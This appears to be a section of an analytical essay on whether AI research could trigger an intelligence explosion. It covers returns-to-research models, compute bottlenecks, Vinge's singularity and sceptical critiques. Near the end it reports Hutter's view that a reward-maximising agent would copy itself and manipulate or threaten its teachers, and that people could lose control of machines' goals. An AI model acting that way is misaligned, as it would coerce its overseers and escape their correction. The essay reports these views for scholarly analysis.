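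He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led, through fission, to an average of $k$ new neutrons. The reaction dies away when $k$ is below 1 and grows when $k$ is above 1. The Chicago reactor ran at a $k$ of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the other neutrons, called prompt neutrons, had given the same $k$ on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns.

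Yudkowsky then sketches three positions on AI. On the "intelligence fizzle" view, $k$ is below 1 because many problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. For example, if improvement is the base-10 logarithm of work, 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 3, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the yield only to 3.001. On the "intelligence combustion" view, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson, $k$ is barely above 1. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would join that process and gradually speed it up.

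In the "intelligence explosion", $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short. One argument for it is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this is greatly oversimplified. His better argument is that people never managed to put the gains from farming, science or computers into larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. If so, past growth rates come from a feedback loop without that kind of reinvestment. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from economic history, but it leaves open whether returns will be high once such reinvestment is possible.

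The nuclear comparison can mislead because a reactor with a constant $k$ above 1 grows only exponentially, and an accelerating loop has to meet a stricter condition.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists who study the loop have mostly replaced intelligence with a quantity that has a unit, the efficiency of AI software. If a new algorithm reaches the same test score with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Call efficiency $A$ and the amount of research labour $L$. A standard model of innovation then gives

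$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-b}L^{a}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, and $a$ measures how well research divides among many researchers. When $a = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When $a$ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

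While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies hire. If hiring proceeds at a steady rate, efficiency settles into steady growth as well. The right side of the equation can stay constant only if the rise in $L^a$ exactly offsets the fall in $A^{-b}$, which means that

$$g_A = \frac{a}{b}\,g_L$$

where $g_A$ and $g_L$ are the two growth rates. The ratio $r = a/b$ is the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Historical data can therefore provide an estimate of $r$, because both growth rates are at least roughly measurable.

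Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so $L$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{-b} \times A^{a} = A^{a-b}$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, so that $r$ exceeds 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down, and at exactly 1 it is exponential. When $r$ is above 1, the equation is the hyperbolic one, with $\varepsilon = a - b$, so this view can lead to the same formula as Roodman's. But here each constant describes a property of research that people can study separately from the curve.

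Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the doubling time by $2^{b-a}$. If the first doubling takes 12 months and $a = 1$, then with $b = 0.5$ each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into about 41 months. With $b = 1.5$, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long.

| Doublings of efficiency | Months elapsed, $r = 2$ | Months elapsed, $r = 1$ | Months elapsed, $r = 2/3$ |
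|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 36 | 53 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 60 | 135 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 120 | 898 |

Efficiency can follow the same curve in both cases while people do the research. Suppose it doubled every 12 months for a decade. If $r$ is 2, research effort must have doubled every 24 months. If $r$ is two-thirds, effort must have doubled every 8 months. Handing the research to machines then leads to an explosion in the first case and a slowdown in the second. To tell the cases apart, a forecaster has to know how much effort went into the progress, which trend extrapolation leaves out.

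The table also assumes that machines begin at the old pace. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect a jump at the start, because shortly after AI could do all of the research, it would be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With such a jump, even a loop that eventually dies out can cause a few years of very abrupt change. Suppose the jump makes progress ten times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 1.2 months. Even with $r$ at two-thirds, efficiency would rise 128-fold in about 30 months, rather than seven years at the old pace. After that, a doubling would again take about a year.

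### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ by comparing the pace of software progress in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power used in 2012 to get the same results, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

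Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The published estimates include those in a follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

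| Source | Basis | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

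Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. A forecaster who took them at face value would think an explosion somewhat more likely than not, but would have very little confidence in that conclusion.

Some of the estimates may also be too high. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86, both as continuous yearly rates. But researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, which presumably contributed to the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computing power as a research input and weight each input by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.19. If the computing power used for research grew that fast, Tadepalli's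 ratio would be between 0.77 and 1.07, depending on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a value of about 1, based on efficiency and inputs that each tripled every year.

The numerator, the rate at which software efficiency improves, is at least as uncertain. Estimates run from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, to tenfold a year when they include everything done afterwards. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

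If the loop takes hold, the amount of progress that follows depends on more than $r$. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines $r$ with the size of the initial jump and the distance to physical limits. They guess that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Three years of progress in one is fast, but it is a long way from making AI the last invention that people need ever make.

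### Which research the machines can do

The derivation treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones add up to a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. Capability gains increase the share of tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to be fast enough, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks left to people slow the research down, and with capability gains alone the same amount of machine labour is spread over more and more tasks. Research need never become fully automatic, as long as the share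 of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates capability gains using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon shifts to AI about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives returns of 3.45 on the capability side, well above the threshold of 1, although the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

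The argument depends heavily on that conversion, which assumes that an AI laboratory's work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, and that length is what makes a task hard for AI. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task, which would be a better basis, but it publishes only totals.

Tadepalli drew values for his inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The more reliable finding is that efficiency gives lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws, so limits on efficiency seem more likely to stop the loop than limits on what machines can do.

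Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition differently. They multiply the strengths of the links in the loop, each expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms raise AI capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. The loop accelerates if the product exceeds 1. For the link between algorithms and capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and find a strength of about 6.5. With the returns to research at about 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15% for the loop to accelerate. A rough calculation based on engineers' reports suggests that the increase has lately been no more than 9% per point, though it is probably rising.

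Their framework also shows a weak step in Good's reasoning. A machine that does all the research as well as people do, at the same cost, would complete the feedback loop, but each advance might still do too little to speed up the next. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, full automation produces a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

A loop that accelerates today might not keep accelerating. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts and consider them very likely. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making existing code run faster, and least with new designs that take a large training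 run to test.

A related possibility is that the loop makes AI better mainly at improving AI. The abilities that speed up algorithm research could improve rapidly while those needed in most of the economy improve at an ordinary pace, perhaps because the latter depend on data that is slow to collect. That would be an intelligence explosion by the definition in terms of $A$, but not the one Good and Chalmers described, since both meant intelligence in general.

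### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that ideas about AI have to be tested on computers. A laboratory with a million brilliant researchers and one small computer would mostly wait for results. If the stock of chips is fixed, AI labour can multiply while the capacity to run experiments stays the same.

Whether this stops the loop depends on how far labour can replace computing power in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies.

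With $\sigma$ above 1, the loop accelerates only if $r$ exceeds 1, the usual condition. With $\sigma$ exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort feeds back, so if labour accounts for half of it, $r$ must exceed 2. None of the central estimates is that high. With $\sigma$ below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without machines, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

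The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies responded by using much more of it per researcher, that suggests the two can replace each other. A first regression gave $\sigma = 2.58$, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

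The second regression accounted for the growth of AI models. An experiment may be informative only if it is close in size to the leading models, which became far more expensive to train. The price of the second input, measured in near-frontier experiments, therefore rose instead of falling. This regression gave $\sigma = -0.10$. The theoretical model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

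The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the input. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them, and the data are too poor to settle the question. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. The figures for spending on research computing are mostly guesswork. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assume that this spending was a third of spending on training at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90% of research computing and final training runs 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, the second result in particular could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming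 that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

One reply in defense of the explosion, from Eth and Davidson, is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are good enough, but not if research requires experiments near the frontier, because better algorithms raise the frontier by as much as they stretch the computing power. The disagreement therefore depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed skill at extrapolation doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, each chip would yield more and more useful experiments, and computing power would limit research less.

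A limit can also be so high that it hardly matters. Suppose computing power and labour start out equally important, and labour then becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed. With $\sigma = 0.5$, research effort can at most double. With $\sigma = 0.7$ it can rise about fivefold, and with $\sigma = 0.9$ about 500-fold. Economists would call computing power a bottleneck in all three cases, but in the third a great deal would happen before research effort reached its limit. A planner therefore needs to know how far $\sigma$ is below 1.

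Another form of the objection concerns the computing power used for training itself. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that is typical, better algorithms soon stop helping a company that doesn't add chips. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and they might look for other methods if their hardware were fixed.

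Given these arguments, a software explosion is still possible but considerably less likely than the estimates of $r$ alone suggest. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't reflect them, because his model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not the ones that run their experiments. Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on old data won't settle the question, so they propose experiments. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company would randomly assign amounts of labour and computing power to its research teams and compare the results. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper.

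### Three loops

If a shortage of chips stops the software loop, the obvious remedy is more and better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

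| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About $10^{13}$ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce a new stock of chips | About 65% | A further $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further $10^{5}$ times, and $10^{9}$ times beyond that with solar energy captured in space |

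The loops with the longest delays have the best chance of accelerating. For chips, Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of all research inputs has led to five doublings of computing power per dollar. Counting only intellectual work would lower that figure, but it would have to fall a long way to reach 1. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots lifts the returns above 1, unless raw materials become scarce faster than people and machines find ways around the scarcity.

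The odds rise to about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. These estimates apply only if AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), who give these odds in the note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, call their analysis rough and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

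The delays limit how fast the loop can run, as the slow neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. In the equation with $r = 2$, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks, which is impossible if each round requires a three-month training run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten the runs. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, but it can't also use that gain to train a better model. Fine-tuning and other improvements made after training take much less time, and Davidson and colleagues expect them to come first. In the third loop, the delay remains years long until machines find a faster way to build factories. An explosion that needed new factories would therefore be much slower, at least at first, than one that needed only software.

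Physical limits also make the total possible progress finite, whereas the equations let it go to infinity. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold increase in effective computing power as one jump like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The whole range they allow for software is about four such jumps, with two more from chip technology and two to five from chip production. The feedback loop could explain why progress would speed up, but to estimate how capable the resulting machines would be, they still have to extrapolate the recent trend relating computing power to ability.

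## The view that the singularity is a limit on prediction

It is hard to estimate how capable future machines would be because they may be more intelligent than the people making the estimate. Some writers call this difficulty the singularity. They use the word for a limit on what people can know in advance, however technology progresses.

The remark by John von Neumann that began the discussion is less definite. In Ulam's paraphrase, from his 1958 tribute *John von Neumann*, human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue" beyond the "essential singularity". This predicts that life will change greatly, which is different from saying that nobody can foresee the change. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles on no value and comes arbitrarily close to every value. That would suit a claim about unpredictability, but one paraphrased sentence can't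 show whether von Neumann meant it, and Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the tribute in haste.

### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes the remark and notes that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge thinks the essential step is creating minds greater than human ones. He argues that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out actions in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would lead to a future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

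Speed alone wouldn't make the future unpredictable, because people could in principle study a fast mind's work at their own pace. Vinge calls a human-like mind on a faster clock "weakly superhuman" and contrasts it with a strongly superhuman mind, which thinks in ways people cannot. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might also copy themselves, merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. Human ideas about the self and good and evil assume separate, stable minds, so a forecaster would lack suitable concepts as well as data.

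His evidence that people were already running into this limit came from science fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was close. This evidence is fairly weak, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow, while a forecaster who wants to know how much energy a civilisation will use does not.

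Vinge estimated when prediction would fail by ordinary extrapolation from the trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that brain cells might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case superhuman intelligence might never arrive.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. He thought the technological singularity was more like the rise of humankind among the animals than like the arrival of the printing press or farming. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years,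 from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. The difference matters for prediction because forecasters can revise their models during a soft takeoff.

Vinge (2007) put the limit more strongly in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, so long-term thinking is impractical if a singularity is coming. If none is coming, planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

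Most of the talk concerned that second possibility. People might never learn to write software that uses powerful hardware well. In that case, large projects would fail, demand for better chips would fall, and Moore's law would end even though no physical barrier had been reached. After that, Vinge could imagine a nuclear war, a long golden age, or repeated collapses and recoveries.

He could picture these futures but knew very little about their risks, such as how fast a civilisation recovers from disaster. He attributed this to humanity having only one history to learn from. Similarly, people can't work out the dangers of a diet from their own lives alone, so researchers have to follow thousands of people.

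### Errors that can be calculated

Individual technologies do provide many cases to learn from. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 of them, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They treat the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. If costs instead scattered around a fixed trend line, a bad year would have no lasting effect.

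A forecaster who has $m$ past yearly changes takes their average as an estimate of $\mu$ and extends the line $\tau$ years from the latest cost. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks add $K^2$ to the variance of the error every year. The estimated slope is also slightly off, and the resulting error grows in proportion to the distance ahead. Together they give a variance of

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

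The two parts are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the slope contributes more.

In practice, shocks in neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, which makes the errors larger. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a parameter $\theta$, which they set at 0.63 because that value best matched the errors they observed. If $h$ stands for the bracket in the formula above, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

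$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[(1+\theta)^2\,h - 2\theta\left(1+\frac{h}{m}\right)\right]$$

Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. For them $\mu = -0.10$, $K = 0.15$ and $m = 33$. The formula gives the logarithm of their cost a standard deviation of 0.47 five years ahead and 1.16 twenty years ahead. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the central forecast, which is a factor of 2.6 either way at five years and a factor of 10 at twenty.

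| Years ahead of 2013 | Central forecast per watt | 95% range | Chance of a price above 2013's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 | 4% |

At twenty years, the top of the forecast price range is about a hundred times the bottom, so the forecast is little use for setting a budget. But the forecaster is more confident at twenty years than at five that the price will have fallen, because the expected fall grows faster than the error. This ordinary limit on extrapolation is gradual and affects some questions much more than others.

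Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from past dates, using only the six years of costs up to each date. Across 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors grew over time about as much as the formula predicts. Progress was slightly slower than forecast furthest ahead, where data were scarce. The test probably makes the method look a little better than it is, because they used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving. That excluded nuclear electricity, whose costs rose, but a forecaster at the time could not have known to leave it out.

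Basing the forecast on a plausible cause doesn't improve it much either. Wright's law predicts cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law's errors were usually in the same direction as the simple trend's and similar in size.

### In kind or in degree

Farmer and Lafond's formula bases the width of its forecast range on past shocks, so it no longer applies if something new starts to produce them. The errors stayed within bounds despite sudden changes of trend in the data, but all these changes happened to technologies that people were developing. Superhuman minds would be a new source of shocks, so Vinge's limit is not just a wider version of the same range. Von Foerster's margin of error failed for a similar reason, since it left out the possibility that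 families would want fewer children.

Vinge and his critics argued over this in 1998. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. An open debate by email followed, part of which survives in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). There Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson complained that this seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

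Michael Lorrey, another participant, proposed that the singularity is a horizon, which moves away as people approach it. People who improved their own minds would also see further, so they would never reach the point where understanding fails. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and because someone who went through it might not be the same person afterward. Similarly, an embryo develops into a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo gradually came to see further.

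Damien Sullivan argued that people had already passed this point, because no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 and companies routinely make things too complex for any one person to understand. He added that people might dissolve into an inhuman pool of thinking abilities while an economist recorded only a modest rise in output.

This is probably the best argument for a difference of degree, because it separates understanding from prediction. An airline can forecast what a 747 will cost to run without employing anyone who understands the whole aircraft. But companies consist of people, and forecasts about them rely heavily on knowing what people want and how they respond to prices. Much of that knowledge would stop being useful if other minds made the decisions. So Vinge's limit does differ in kind in one respect, because forecasters could not use the past record to calculate how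 wrong they might be, though they could still have good reasons to expect some things rather than others.

### What forecasters could still know

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the debate, questioned the common argument that superhuman minds would be as unintelligible to us as we are to insects. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it avoids large animals, including people, and this often saves it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived around humans. Finney concluded that a simple creature can predict a complex one at the level of detail its own model covers. Insects can't foresee a new insecticide, but the comparison does show that a creature can still make some correct predictions about a far more intelligent one.

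Physical limits are the safest basis for predictions about what follows a singularity. A contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* pointed out that whoever passed through the singularity still could not fly faster than light. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adds that physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Chalmers, whose analysis Hutter largely adopts, also lists possible limits on intelligence itself, which would constrain machines as well as people.

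Hutter, an AI researcher, thinks the outcome of competition among machines would be partly predictable too. Whatever goals the first machines have, those that seek more computing power will tend to get more of it and to spread, so a society of competing machines would soon consist mainly of resource-seekers. We can predict this without knowing what any of them is thinking, but only if there are many of them and nothing restrains the competition. Hutter accepts that a single mind, or a tightly regulated society, could be quite different and more peaceful.

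A third kind of prediction starts from a mind's goals. Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue supports the strong claim about individual moves, but the winner of a game can still be predictable. A spectator who could never guess the computer's next move could safely bet on it against a beginner, because its designers built it to win. Hutter applies the same reasoning to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that pursues reward as well as possible in any computable environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but people can still reason about how it would behave. Hutter thinks it would probably copy itself if that served its goals, and manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward.

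Predictions of this kind are only as reliable as the forecaster's knowledge of the machine's goal. People knew that Deep Blue was built to win at chess, but Hutter expects that people would eventually lose control of the goals of advanced machines as those machines built others.

Hutter also expects outsiders to miss most of the detail. A society of advanced machines would have good reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Outsiders might still measure coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, but he doubts they could connect these with intelligence.

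### Forecasts from beyond the wall

If nothing beyond the singularity could be foreseen, people would also have no grounds for any forecast they base on it, including Vinge's own. He writes in his 1993 abstract that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives. He goes on to say that progress will be much faster, that human extinction is possible, and that immortality would be achievable if things went well.

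Ignorance of what follows the singularity doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely. A pessimist might reply that few possible futures have room for people, but that argument requires a way to count possible futures and a reason to think that superhuman minds won't favour the few that suit people. Someone with both would already know quite a lot about what follows the singularity.

Vinge seems to have been aware of the difficulty. In the 1998 debate, he said that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. In his more careful statements, he also calls the future only "less understandable" or "less knowable". This comparative claim is much easier to defend than the flatworm analogy, and it is compatible with everything that Finney and Hutter think people could predict.

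In this form, the view adds a condition to trend extrapolation. It doesn't propose a trend of its own, and even its date came from the hardware trend. Extending a cost trend makes sense while whatever produced it continues, and so far people have produced it by inventing things and deciding what to build. Vinge identifies a development that could end this, after which forecasters should stop trusting error ranges calculated from the human record.

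Farmer and Lafond's method could help people notice if that had happened. About one cost in twenty should fall outside the method's 95% range. If a much larger share did so across many unrelated technologies, the old process would probably have changed, though the method would not show what had replaced it.

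## The view that no singularity is in prospect

Other writers expect technological power to keep growing by the same process as before, without a singularity. Some of them still expect machines to surpass people. Walsh, for example, thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he expected no runaway growth.

The best argument for this view is that an invention changes the world only after several other steps. Somebody has to turn a better AI model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms have to reorganise around it. Most production also needs things that AI may not improve much, such as land, energy and other people's consent. When one step speeds up, the others become the limit, so the world changes at roughly the pace of the slowest. If this is right, AI research could advance rapidly for years without a sudden change in the growth of technological power.

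### Inventions and their effects

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denied that technology was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could name only computing and reproductive technologies such as the pill as changes of similar weight in his own. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labour more finely, and he didn't count either as technological progress.

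Nordmann chose the items in his comparison, so it has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones. One reader who tried to confirm it by listing what had changed since about 1957 ended up with a very long list. Nordmann also claimed that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated". This was already wrong about stroke in 2008, because the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States had more than halved since 1970.

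A weaker version of his point still holds. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 children die young, and that medicine then cuts this rate by 80% in each generation. The first cut saves 80 children, the second 16 and the third about 3. Medicine improves by the same percentage each time, but each generation sees a smaller change. So technology can progress steadily, or even accelerate, while its effect on ordinary life shrinks. This is a problem for anyone who infers from a curve of technical performance that human life will be transformed.

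Nordmann added that even a real acceleration would not justify extending the curve. Moore's law held so well partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Nobody had done this for medicine or neuroscience, yet enthusiasts applied similar curves to those fields. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some forecasters concluded that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending the bits took intense concentration, and that removing this limit required far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

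The forecast was too early, but not absurd. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The teams used machine learning to decode attempted speech, without a general theory of how thoughts relate to the brain.

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that exponential growth is common, and that even a bank account at 1% interest grows exponentially. Computing is remarkable for its rate of growth, with about 33 doublings in fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and thinks virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

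Christiano replied in a comment on the post that the population growth rate had risen a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1% a year. He added that growth rates don't have to rise forever. If economic growth reached 100% a year before levelling off, most people would call that a singularity. The research loop also provides a theoretical basis for faster-than-exponential growth. Felten's objection works only if a singularity has to involve a literal infinity.

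### Obstacles to runaway intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines could have general intelligence and approach the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down.

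One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting a singularity is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem rather than in whoever works on it. Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, which the chip industry kept going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing its research effort 18-fold.

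That example is weaker than it looks. In those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the result. In terms of the research loop, $r$ was about 5, far above the threshold of 1, so such a loop would still accelerate even though ideas became much harder to find. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion already allow for diminishing returns, so the dispute is about how much returns diminish. For software, the estimates that Tadepalli collected fall on both sides of the threshold.

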